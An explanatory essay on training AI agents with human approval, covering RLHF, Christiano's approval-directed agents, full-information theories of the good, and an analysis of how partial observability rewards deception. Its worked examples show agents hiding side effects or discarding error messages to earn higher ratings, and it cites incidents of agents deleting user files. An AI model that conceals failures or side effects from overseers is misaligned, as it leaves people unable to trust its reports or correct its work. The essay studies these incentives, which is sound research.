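# Actual and fully informed human approval as training targets for AI agents, and the problem of unobserved side effects

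## What is an agent trained on approval, and which approval does it pursue?

Developers can train an agent on human approval without first writing down its goal as a formula. A person rates what the agent did or proposes to do, and training then makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Developers have used versions of this method on most of the leading language models. But people rate on the information they have, so an agent can earn a high rating for something they would have rejected had they known more.

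An agent here is any system that observes a situation and acts on it. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and its reward is the number that training increases. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains these terms with a thermostat. It observes a room's temperature, can switch a heater on or off, and receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first it flips the switch at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds of trial and error, it settles on a policy of turning the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Reinforcement learning is this loop of acting, collecting reward and adjusting the policy.

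A thermometer can supply the thermostat's reward, but no instrument can score a tidy office or a good summary of a contract, so designers turned to people's judgement. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had people train a program to play Tetris by sending it positive or negative signals as they watched. The program built a model of its trainer's reactions and made whichever move it predicted would earn the most reward. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average. In this framework, a move is correct if the trainer deems it correct, whatever its result in the game.

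Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the idea to language models. In Lambert's account, engineers start with a model that continues text and first train it to answer questions. They then ask people which of several answers is better, and use these judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. RLHF was the main part of this later phase of training when ChatGPT came out. Developers now use other methods too, notably training on problems whose answers a computer can check, but RLHF is still the main tool for preferences that nobody can write down.

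The overseer is the human whose approval trains or guides the agent, with or without the help of tools such as a program that flags suspicious steps. An overseer can judge what a step is likely to lead to as well as what has already happened. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) have the overseer rate each step by how useful it seems for the rest of the task, and train the agent on that rating without waiting for the outcome. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) continues this work by building the approval rating from two learned predictors, one for the probability that a step belongs to the intended behaviour and one for the probability that it belongs to a cheat.

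### A clean floor and a hidden drain

An agent working on a task usually changes other things too. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, treats side effects as effects unrelated to the agent's main objective. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes them more plainly as changes to the world that nobody asked for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives an early example, a fictional office-cleaning robot that might disturb its surroundings while pursuing its goal.

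Software agents now provide real cases. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits involving agents with access to people's files. Overwriting files accounted for 44% of the harmful operations and deleting them for 39%. In 42% of the reports, there was harm outside the project the agent was working on. While installing a server, one agent corrupted a settings file and then deleted it, along with the user's server configurations and access tokens. The study found that neither users nor agents can reliably recognise what an agent's commands do to a file system. The reports include only harm that somebody eventually noticed, so they probably undercount unobserved side effects, which do not appear in anything the overseer sees before giving approval.

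In an invented example of this difficulty, a robot cleans a workshop floor with solvent and then has to get rid of the used solvent. It can carry the solvent to a drum or pour it down a drain that is hidden from view. Either way the floor ends up clean, which is worth 10 points. The robot loses 3 points for the time it takes to use the drum and only 1 for the time it takes to use the drain, but solvent in the drain does 20 points of damage. The true value of using the drum is therefore 10 − 3 = 7, and that of using the drain is 10 − 1 − 20 = −11.

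An unsuspecting overseer sees a clean floor and a quick job, and gives the robot a 9. The same overseer would have given it a 7 if it had used the drum. These ratings are *actual approval*, the rating the overseer gives based on the information they have at the time. *Fully informed approval* is the rating the overseer would give if they had and understood all the relevant information. That condition is hard to define in general, but it is clear enough in this example. The *approval gap* is actual approval minus fully informed approval for the same action.

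| Where the solvent goes | Floor | Time | Damage | Actual approval | Fully informed approval | Approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drum | +10 | −3 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden drain | +10 | −1 | −20 | 9 | −11 | 20 |

A robot rewarded on actual approval learns to use the drain, which scores 9 to the drum's 7. Fully informed approval would favor the drum, because it lowers the drain's score to −11 and leaves the drum's at 7. The overseer rates honestly, and correctly as far as they can see, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would only teach the robot to use the drain more reliably.

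A gap that is the same for every action does not change which action the robot chooses. If the overseer overrated both methods by 20 points, the drum would get 27 and the drain 9, so the robot would use the drum. Training goes wrong when the gap favours one action by enough to reverse their order. An unseen side effect that only one of the actions has can cause this.

Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The drain example fits this definition. The condition that the designer understands has the same role as "fully informed" in the definition above. They also count sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they probably want to hear, as a case where the human rating is itself the faulty reward.

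*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines approval formally. δ(s, a) is the human's approval of action a in situation s, and δ(s, a₁) > δ(s, a₂) if the human prefers a₁ to a₂. An approval-optimal policy maximises expected δ in every situation. With ratings of 9 and 7, the approval-optimal policy in the workshop is to use the drain. The paper's theoretical results exclude this case because they assume a user who knows the environment well enough that the action with the highest approval also has the best long-run results. That assumption is reasonable for isolating the problem the paper studies, an agent that tampers with its own ratings, but it fails in the workshop because the overseer doesn't know about the drain.

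### Two designs that share a name

So far the robot's reward has been a rating that someone actually gave. In his 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano instead proposed an agent, Arthur, that estimates the rating a human, Hugh, would give each available action "if he considered it at length". Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In Christiano's easiest case, Arthur has a system that can assign probabilities to English sentences. Arthur would use it to estimate how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if Hugh understood the current situation and had a few hours to decide.

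Under this proposal, Hugh rates actions only hypothetically, so he can oversee many agents at once and spend his time on something else. The hypothetical Hugh can also think for much longer than the real one has time to, with the help of powerful computers, many assistants, or hindsight.

The rating has to be an *expected* one because Arthur will often be unsure what Hugh would say, and this affects how Hugh should rate. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows for sure whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh should give a terrible rating to a crossing that ends in collapse and only a slightly reduced one to needless caution, or rate crossing highly only when Arthur knows the bridge is safe. Christiano thought Hugh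 should probably do both.

The two designs differ in which rating the agent pursues, not in whether it learns from rewards or acts on predicted ratings. Knox and Stone's Tetris player, like Arthur, predicted a human's rating and took the action with the highest prediction. But it predicted the rating the trainer would actually give based on what was visible on the screen. A cleaning robot built the same way would predict 9 for the drain and 7 for the drum, so it would use the drain. Arthur instead predicts a considered rating, which nobody may ever have given.

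The imagined Hugh has to know about the drain as well as think for a long time. An overseer who spends a week thinking about a clean floor and a quick job will still arrive at 9. In a follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano wrote that to evaluate an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know everything the system knows, and nothing more. By that standard, the robot uses the drum if it knows where the drain leads. If it doesn't know, the drain may still look like the better choice. Christiano's target and fully informed approval therefore agree about damage the agent can foresee, but can differ where the agent is as ignorant as the human.

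Later writers often leave out the condition. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) summarises the proposal as designing AI systems to maximise approval for their actions. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* describes an approval-directed agent as one whose goal is to maximise the score it receives from an overseer. Both descriptions fit the robot that pours solvent down the drain.

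The distinction is even less clear in practice, because Arthur has to learn what Hugh would say, and the obvious source is what Hugh has said. Christiano discussed a version that learns from examples in the 2014 essay, but was less comfortable with it and wouldn't have wanted to use it in a high-stakes situation. By the follow-up, he preferred learning from labelled examples because engineers could build it straight away. However, people must actually do the reflection before its results can serve as training data, so it has to be fairly short, perhaps a week of interaction between humans and existing AI systems. Christiano called it a big open question whether this would leave the human informed enough to judge. If the person providing the labels only glanced at the floor, the labels record actual approval, whichever design they are used to train.

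### Why approval looked attractive

Christiano was arguing against the usual picture of advanced AI as a machine that pursues a goal. He claimed first that approval is easier to specify. To judge outcomes directly, an overseer would need to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe. Judging one action is a much smaller task, and designers could start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both together. He also thought approval would avoid locking in mistakes. A machine with the wrong goal might never correct it, whereas an approval-directed agent in an unforeseen situation does what its overseer would approve of there, which can include repairing its own design. Finally, he expected the design to fail gracefully. If Hugh felt apathetic and rated actions only superficially, Arthur would behave lackadaisically rather than aggressively pursue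 a distorted version of Hugh's values, and people would soon notice.

He conceded that this approach can limit performance. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so at chess he would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the ones that win. Knox and Stone's results are somewhat similar. Their program peaked at about 66 lines a game, while the best self-taught program in their comparison eventually cleared more than 586,000. The comparison is loose, though, because their program reached its peak after three games and the other needed 3,000.

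Christiano qualified the claim about graceful failure by saying that people would notice the mistake quickly unless Hugh "deliberately approved of actions that concealed the mistake". He also warned that if the designers accidentally specified some other overseer in Hugh's place, that overseer would have a motive to approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would find the bug and fix it. He thought this unlikely because a botched attempt to specify Hugh would probably not produce another mind as capable as Hugh, but he considered the version that learns from examples particularly prone to such trouble.

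In the workshop, the person who glances at the clean floor hasn't deliberately approved of any concealment, and the robot isn't hostile to anyone, so Christiano's claim that careless rating won't produce malice holds up. But his expectation that people will soon notice fails, because the solvent is out of sight whatever anyone intended, and the robot gets another 9 the next time it uses the drain.

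## What would fully informed approval be?

The definition of fully informed approval doesn't specify what the overseer has to know about, whether "all the relevant information" includes facts the agent itself lacks, how long the overseer may think, or who chooses what the overseer reads and in what order. These questions didn't matter in the workshop, because anyone who learns about the damage takes 20 points off the drain's rating. In other cases, different answers give different ratings for the same action.

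*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes between AI systems that follow a person's expressed intentions, those that follow the preferences revealed by the person's behaviour, and those that follow informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if they were rational and informed. Actual approval is closest to an expressed intention, since the overseer states it and may be mistaken. Fully informed approval is a kind of informed preference.

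Gabriel points out that designers who aim at informed preferences can't rely on observation alone, because they have to correct the preferences they observe. Information also doesn't improve anyone's motives. On David Hume's view, which Gabriel cites, a person can have all the facts, reason well, and still want to harm themselves or others. The rating of −11 assumes an overseer who cares about the damage, and one who knows that the solvent is running into a neighbour's well but doesn't mind will go on giving the drain a 9.

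### What the overseer has to know

To be fully informed, the overseer needs to know not only what the robot did but also the consequences, or at least how likely they are. An overseer who knows that the robot poured solvent down the drain, but wrongly assumes that the drain leads to a treatment tank, will still give the action a 9.

The agent's reasons can matter too. Christiano considered an AI system deciding whether to take its user's brain apart to learn from it. The user might conceivably approve, but only if the system had enough justified confidence in its judgement and the case was urgent enough. A system with good grounds and a system making a wild guess could propose the same act, but the user should rate them differently, which requires knowing what the system believes and why.

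It is less obvious whether the overseer should also know things that the agent doesn't. Suppose a leak in the drainpipe causes the damage in the workshop, and the robot doesn't know about the leak. An overseer with all the facts rates the drain −11. An overseer who knows only what the robot knows rates it 9. If the robot instead assigns a probability p to a leak, this second overseer should rate the drain 9 − 20p, which is below the drum's 7 when p exceeds 10%.

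| What the overseer knows | Drum | Drain | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the facts | 7 | −11 | Drum |
| What the robot knows, if it is unaware of the leak | 7 | 9 | Drain |
| What the robot knows, if it thinks a leak 5% likely | 7 | 8 | Drain |
| What the robot knows, if it thinks a leak 20% likely | 7 | 5 | Drum |

Christiano defended the narrower standard with the example of an AI system that must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. People might discover which box holds it if they reflected long enough. But to guide the system, they only have to work out which box is more likely to hold the diamond, given what the system knows and how long it has to think.

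The workshop example partly supports him. A robot that thinks a leak is 5% likely, and tries to predict the rating of a fully informed overseer, expects 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × (−11) = 8. The less informed overseer would also give 8, so the robot uses the drain under either standard. Asking for a fully informed rating doesn't give the robot knowledge it lacks. But it does change how people should judge the robot's choice afterwards, and it would change the training data if somebody found the leak and corrected the rating.

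The two standards agree only if the overseer gives graded ratings. Suppose the robot can also inspect the pipe, losing half a point, and then use whichever method is better. This scores 8.5 if the pipe is sound and 6.5 if it leaks. At a 5% chance of a leak, the average is 8.4, which is higher than for the drain or the drum, so a robot that is uncertain about the pipe ought to inspect it. But an overseer who knows the state of the pipe and names only the best action would never name inspection, because the drain is better if the pipe is sound and the drum is better if it leaks.

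### The advisor who knows everything

Philosophers ran into similar problems when they tried to define what is good for a person. The simplest theory is that something is good for you if you want it. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) gives the counterexample of someone who wants a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. Full-information accounts therefore base what is good for a person on what they would want if they knew more.

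Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), puts desires through a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly and vividly confronts a desire with the relevant information that the science of the day and public evidence can supply. Velleman's *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) retells Brandt's case of a Harvard professor weighing a job offer in Los Angeles. Brandt advises the professor to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after going through this process.

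Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, saw the appeal of tying a person's good to their own motivations, since this helps to explain why people take an interest in it. But in a passage that the writer Gwern quotes in *Against Utilitarianism*, Loeb objected that limiting the information would make a person's good depend implausibly on the science of their day. That is a fair objection to a definition of the good, but the same limit is an advantage in a standard that a working overseer has to meet, because nobody can brief an overseer on science that doesn't exist yet.

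Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, removed the limit. He imagined giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and called the resulting person A+. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill abroad and craves milk. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, so he would want Lonnie to want clear liquids instead.

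Railton asks what A+ wants for A, rather than for himself, because A+ already has all the information and needs no more, but might well want more if he were back in A's place. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and needs to look up the times, which their fully informed counterpart already knows. The pipe inspection is another such case. An informed overseer has to rate the robot's options with the robot's ignorance in mind.

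### Objections from Sobel and Rosati

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argued that the whole approach is unworkable. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* reconstructs his case as resting on the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave them unable to judge another without bias. An advisor who had to compare all of a person's possible lives would therefore need to live each one, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. Sobel doubted that suddenly remembering a life would be enough like living it, and thought the process might even drive the advisor mad. An advisor used to perfection might also conclude that the ordinary person would be better off dead. And since people's outlooks change over time, each person would have many informed versions, who might give conflicting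 advice.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, raised a related doubt about whether such an advisor is possible. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, explains it through a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, you have to be a certain sort of person. Anyone who could fully appreciate both would be so changeable that they would have no personality of their own on which to base a preference.

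Rosati also asked why a person should care what this advisor wants. In Norlin's example, a woman upsets her friends by pointing out their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand how the friends feel, but the woman has none, so she may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin adds that someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants them to. Railton had already conceded part of this objection in a footnote, where he wrote that giving people the information might change the wants he hoped to measure. For an AI developer, the danger is that a sufficiently informed overseer becomes a different person, who would approve different things.

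It is unclear how much of this applies to overseers. Norlin replied that Rosati's arguments work only against accounts that require a person to know everything about their options. Rosati herself might accept an account that required everything the person is *capable* of knowing. Murphy (1999) likewise suggested that a more modest information requirement might avoid both critics' objections. Gwern disputes a different premise, that the ideal judge must never make a mistake. If the judge is allowed to make mistakes, it can also work with incomplete information, as judges in ordinary life do.

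*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes resolving conflicting advice with a parliament, in which several informed versions of a person vote and trade with one another. None of them has to live every life, so the amnesia becomes unnecessary, but according to the essay, this doesn't clearly deal with the "better off dead" objection. In a comment on the essay, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky separates knowing about a desire from having it. An advisor can know that addiction would make a person think heroin is a great idea, and still not treat that as a reason to give them the drug.

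These replies seem to answer the objections for most of what an overseer does. An overseer can rate the disposal of a can of solvent without having lived several lives, and learning about a leaking pipe won't change the overseer's character. The objections still apply when an agent proposes something that would change what people are like or what they care about. In those cases, the informed overseer's verdict may depend on which changes the overseer has gone through.

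Shemmer suggests a constraint that helps separate the two kinds of case. He imagines that your informed self undergoes a religious conversion, which the facts permit but don't require, and now wants you to convert too. On Shemmer's view, the informed self shouldn't give advice that it couldn't justify, even in principle, to somebody you have good reason to trust. A low rating for the drain meets this constraint because the overseer can point to the leak, but a rating that rests on the conversion doesn't. Shemmer argues that the resulting theory still doesn't match our intuitions about well-being, but a standard for rating an agent's actions doesn't have to be a theory of well-being.

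The same difference makes a charge of circularity less serious for developers. Shemmer notes that if the informed self has to be benevolent, the theory defines well-being in terms of a concern for well-being. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either is circular or struggles to explain why its verdicts should matter to people. But developers aren't trying to define the good, so they can choose overseers whose motives they trust.

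### How long to think, and in what order

Christiano worried that very long reflection could produce surprising answers. He might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. He preferred to ask what he would say after a few hours at his desk under completely normal conditions. Answers reached after a short period are easier to predict, and the person has less time to reach unexpected lines of thought.

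An overseer cannot take in everything a capable agent knows in a few hours, let alone everything that is true, so somebody has to choose what the overseer reads and in what order. Railton touched on the problem of order when he asked whether A+'s wants are definite enough for his theory. We can often say how a person's desires would change if they learned one more fact, and a large change in belief is a series of such small ones. But we can work out what A+ would want this way only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which Railton called a big "if".

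According to one objection in the AI alignment literature, order does matter, because true statements presented in the right order can persuade people of far too much. This can happen even if the agent doesn't lie or intend to manipulate anyone, because training that rewards convincing plans will favour whichever presentations convince people. People may not ask about an effect they would have immediately recognised as important, or they may judge a plan by respectable measures that leave out much of what they value. Once they are invested in a plan, they find reasons to discount its problems.

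The robot might truthfully report that the floor has no residue on it, that the job took less time than usual and that nobody touched the solvent. An overseer who approves without knowing about the leak is missing a relevant fact, so the approval isn't fully informed. The case is harder if the report mentions the leak on its last page, after the overseer has already decided that the robot did well. The rating might have been much lower if the leak had been on the first page. The overseer would have read the same facts either way, and the definition doesn't determine which rating is right.

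One repair is to count an overseer's approval as fully informed only if the rating stays about the same when the overseer learns the facts in a different order, including an order chosen by someone who wants the plan rejected. If the ratings diverge, the agent has no single informed verdict to aim at. The workshop case should pass this test, since few people who understood the leak would disagree about the drain in either order, but a plan to reshape a society's values might fail it.

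With that condition, the version closest to Christiano's is definite enough to serve as a target. The overseer rates one proposed action after a few hours' thought under normal conditions, knowing everything relevant that the agent knows, including how sure the agent is and why it prefers that action. The overseer has to rate on a scale, rather than just approve or reject, so that the ratings can reward caution and inspection. This doesn't settle whether an agent can learn the target from ordinary ratings.

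The all-facts standard is also definite in a closed test environment, where the designers have written down every consequence and can score the agent against them. Outside such an environment, it works better as a reason to correct old ratings when new facts emerge. Unlimited reflection on the whole future is too indefinite to aim at, because the answer may depend on how the overseer changes while reflecting.

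## What does the agent gain from what the human cannot see?

In the workshop, the robot gains 2 points by using the hidden drain, because the overseer, who suspects nothing, gives a quick job 9 and a slow one 7. A warier overseer would give a quick job a lower score, and might come to doubt slow jobs as well, so the robot's gain depends on what the human believes about the part they can't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes this belief in a mathematical model of RLHF and works out what behaviour the training then favours.

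### From true return to apparent return

The model represents the world as a series of *states*, each a complete description of one moment. A run of the task, s, is a sequence of states. Its *true return*, G(s), adds up how much the human values each state, counting everything that happened. But the human gets only an observation of each state, such as a line in a log or a view of the floor, and different runs can produce the same observations, O(s). This is called *partial observability*. In the model, the agent sees the full state.

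From the observations, the human forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability they give to each run s′ that might lie behind what they saw. They value what they saw at the average true return of those runs. This is the apparent return, G_obs:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), with the sum taken over all possible runs s′

As with the leaking pipe, the overseer averages over what might have happened. An overseer who sees a quick job and thinks there is a 5% chance that the robot did damage gives it a score of 8, whether or not it actually did any. In the terms used so far, G_obs is actual approval, G is fully informed approval, and G_obs − G is the approval gap.

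RLHF learns from people's comparisons between runs, which are modeled as noisy choices. If one run looks better by D points, a person picks it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−D)). (This omits a factor for how noisy the person is.) With apparent returns of 9 for the drain and 7 for the drum, the overseer prefers the drain 88% of the time. After enough comparisons, the learning algorithm can recover the 2-point difference from that percentage. Standard RLHF assumes that the human saw everything, so it treats this as a difference in true return and learns G_obs instead of G, give or take a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

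A policy's true value, J, is the average of G over the runs it produces, and J_obs is the average of G_obs. Standard RLHF selects the policy with the highest J_obs. In a blog post also titled *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang gives an equivalent description. J weights the true return of each run by how often the run happens, while J_obs weights it by how often the human believes the run happened.

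### Why looking better means more flattery or less modesty

The human's *overestimation error* on a run, E⁺, is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the *underestimation error*, E⁻, is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero when there is no such excess. An unsuspecting overseer overestimates the drain by 20 points and makes no error about the drum. When answers are simply right or wrong, the average overestimation error is the share of all answers that are wrong but that the human marks as right.

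A single run can't have both errors, so its approval gap always equals E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over all of a policy's runs gives

J_obs − J = average E⁺ − average E⁻

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that RLHF selects with one that is truly best for the human. The selected policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average E⁺ and its J_obs are both higher than the best policy's. It shows *overjustification* if its average E⁻ and its J are both lower, meaning that the human underrates it less but it provides less real value.

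Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, explained these ideas to the podcaster Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, using the example of a child whose parents have asked for a clean house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room, where the parents are trying to watch television, to show them that cleaning is under way. The child really is cleaning, but takes longer and annoys the parents.

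The comparison with a truly good policy keeps the definition of deception from being too broad. A robot that stands still leaves you knowing less than one that reads the phone book to you, but few people would call the first robot deceptive. However, Filan pointed out that if the best possible policy happened to teach the human a great deal, an agent that taught them less could count as deceptive under this definition.

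The paper's main result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It also assumes that the policy RLHF selects isn't truly optimal, and that the truly optimal policy it is compared with doesn't also maximise J_obs. The selected policy must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, whatever the human's belief B.

The proof compares the selected policy with the optimal one. The selected policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so J_obs − J is larger. Average E⁺ minus average E⁻ must then be larger too, so E⁺ must be higher or E⁻ must be lower. A higher E⁺ is deceptive inflation because J_obs is also higher, and a lower E⁻ is overjustification because J is also lower.

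The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions, so it doesn't show how much value could be lost. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates it quantitatively. A worse policy can look best only if the overseer overestimates it, relative to the better policy, by at least as much as its true return falls short. The drain is worth 18 points less than the drum, but an unsuspecting overseer overestimates it by 20, so the robot gains 2 points by choosing it.

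### Hidden errors and long logs

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two software installations in which the human sees only a log. In one, an agent installs a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short command that discards error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts a further r points, because the human dislikes it more than an open one.

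If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there, which is worth 1. Or it may have tried CUDA, failed and hidden the failure, which is worth −4 − r. A human who assigns probability h to a hidden failure values this log at 1 − h(5 + r), and an openly logged failure at −4. The agent therefore scores higher by hiding a failure whenever h is below 5/(5 + r).

That threshold is surprisingly high. If r is 1, it is 5/6, so a human who is 80% sure that a short log conceals a failure will still train the agent to conceal failures. The agent loses 4.8 points from the suspicion and would lose 5 from an admission. If CUDA installs successfully half the time and h is 50%, open logging is worth 3.5 and appears to the human to be worth 3.5, while hiding failures is worth only 3 but appears to be worth 4.5, which makes it an example of deceptive inflation.

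Above the threshold, the agent logs its failures openly, which is the best policy as long as CUDA installs successfully more than a third of the time. If the odds are worse, the agent should stop after installing the driver. Standard RLHF never selects this policy while success is possible at all, however trusting or suspicious the human is, because the agent can try CUDA and hide any failure. The human then sees a success if the installation works, and otherwise sees the same ambiguous short log that stopping would have left.

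A trusting human therefore gets an agent that tries CUDA and hides the failures, while a suspicious one gets an agent that tries CUDA in the open. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, h is 90% and r is 1. Stopping is worth 1, but to the suspicious human it looks as if it were worth −4.4. The agent therefore makes an open attempt, worth −2.5 on average, to avoid looking as if it had hidden one, which is called overjustification.

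The other example reverses the ambiguity. The agent installs Python and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, but the default log shows only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in it. Verbose logging would prove the success but lose r points, because the human doesn't want to read a long log. A success with the default log earns 5 points, and a failure loses 1. When NumPy doesn't appear in the log, the human assigns probability t to the agent having installed it and 1 − t to the agent never having tried.

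An agent that skips NumPy gets 5t for doing nothing. If it uses verbose logging, it gets c(5 − r) − (1 − c), where c is the chance of success. The agent therefore skips NumPy when t is above [c(6 − r) − 1]/5 and uses verbose logging when t is below it. With c at 0.5 and r at 1, this threshold is t = 0.3.

| Policy after installing Python | True value | Apparent value if t = 0.9 | Apparent value if t = 0.1 |
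|---|---|---|---|
| Install NumPy, default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log, but RLHF does not select it for any value of t. Skipping NumPy always looks better to the human because it never produces an error and leaves the same silent log as a successful installation.

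Lang and colleagues checked these thresholds by fitting a reward model to a simulated human's choices and then computing the best policy for that reward model. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where they had predicted. In the NumPy example, the agent chose verbose logging in four settings where the theory predicted skipping. Because the simulated human behaved as the theory assumes, these experiments test the algebra but not whether real people behave that way.

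The same incentive applies to events the agent didn't cause. In another example from the paper, a run sometimes starts badly by chance, and the trained policy gives up reward to hide this. When a run starts well, the policy may give up reward to let the human know. By the same logic, a robot could have a reason to cover up a spill that was there when it arrived.

### How much suspicion keeps the robot honest?

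In the workshop, suppose the drum stands beside the robot on some days, so a quick job can be innocent and worth 9. If the overseer assigns probability p to dumping after a quick finish, the rating is 9 − 20p, as it was for a possible leak. If slow jobs arouse no suspicion, dumping down the drain earns a higher rating than using the drum whenever p is below 0.1.

Suppose the robot has a third option, which is to use the drum and document every step. This takes longer and gives the overseer more to read, so its true value is 5. Its rating is also 5, because nothing is hidden. Suppose also that a slow finish makes the overseer suspect, with probability q, that the robot dumped the solvent and then wasted time. Using the drum without documentation now has an expected rating of 7 − 20q. Documenting every step gets the highest expected rating of the three options when q is above 0.1 and p is above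 0.2.

| Suspicion after a quick finish (p) | Suspicion after a slow finish (q) | Drain | Drum | Documented drum | The robot uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 8 | 7 | 5 | Drain |
| 15% | 0% | 6 | 7 | 5 | Drum |
| 15% | 15% | 6 | 4 | 5 | Drain |
| 30% | 5% | 3 | 6 | 5 | Drum |
| 30% | 15% | 3 | 4 | 5 | Documented drum |

Documentation in the last row is overjustification. The robot loses 2 points of real value by documenting its work, but this removes the overseer's 3-point underestimate of that work.

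More suspicion doesn't always help, because the overseer has to suspect quick jobs more than slow ones. If an overseer is 15% suspicious of quick jobs and trusts slow ones, the robot uses the drum. If the same overseer begins to doubt slow jobs just as much, the robot goes back to the drain, because using the drum now earns less than dumping. For the drum to win without documentation, suspicion of slow jobs (q) has to be below 0.1, and suspicion of quick jobs (p) has to exceed q by more than 0.1.

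At 15% suspicion of both, the labels also stop matching their everyday meaning. The robot that uses the drain shows deceptive inflation. It technically shows overjustification as well, even though it hasn't justified anything to anyone, because its work is worth less than honest work with the drum and the overseer no longer underrates the robot's work. Lang and colleagues also find both in the agent that skips NumPy when t is 0.9.

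Filan suggested thinking of overjustification as a tax on caution. Emmons agreed and didn't consider it a new danger in itself. He also found it somewhat hopeful, because an agent that is trying to look good has an incentive to tell people what it is doing well. The workshop numbers support this relaxed view, since overjustification loses 2 points, while an overseer who is too trusting loses 18.

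The size of the approval gap alone is not enough to judge an agent's choice. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which the best action looks the same as a disastrous one, so the agent chooses a worse action, which the human underrates. In another case, the human overrates the chosen action, but it is still the best one available. Training raises J_obs, which can increase or decrease the gap.

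### Deception without intent

Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" in a broader sense than intending to mislead. They follow Park and colleagues' survey *AI Deception* (2023), which defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. Lang and colleagues identify the false beliefs with a rise in overestimation error and the other goal with a rise in J_obs. A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), bases its definition on signalling theory from the study of deception in animals.

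None of this requires the agent to have any idea of what the human believes. Emmons told Filan that the team deliberately chose a definition that makes no claims about the agent's internal processes, and that trial and error is enough. An agent that tries many commands will occasionally discard an error message by accident. That run gets a better rating, so training makes the command more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the more general point that optimisation can home in on an evaluator's weakness just by keeping the outputs that score well, without any representation of that weakness.

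Some people would still not call this deception, because the system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a stricter definition that requires intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed.

This test gives different answers in the two running examples. If the human were certain never to learn of a failed CUDA installation, the agent would have no reason to discard the error message, so it counts as intending to conceal the failure. But if the overseer were certain to believe that the solvent was in the drum, the robot would still use the drain because it is quicker. The robot benefits from the false belief without intending to cause it. This difference matters very little to someone who has to live with the damage. Lang defends the broader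 definition in the *When Your AIs Deceive You* post on the grounds that the end result is the same.

Concealment doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goals. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies an assistant that shares the human's goals completely, and identifies three incentives for it to obstruct the human's view. There is always an optimal solution in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere, but individual acts of hiding can still be part of good behaviour. This favours a definition based on how far the human overrates the result.

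### A human who knows the policy

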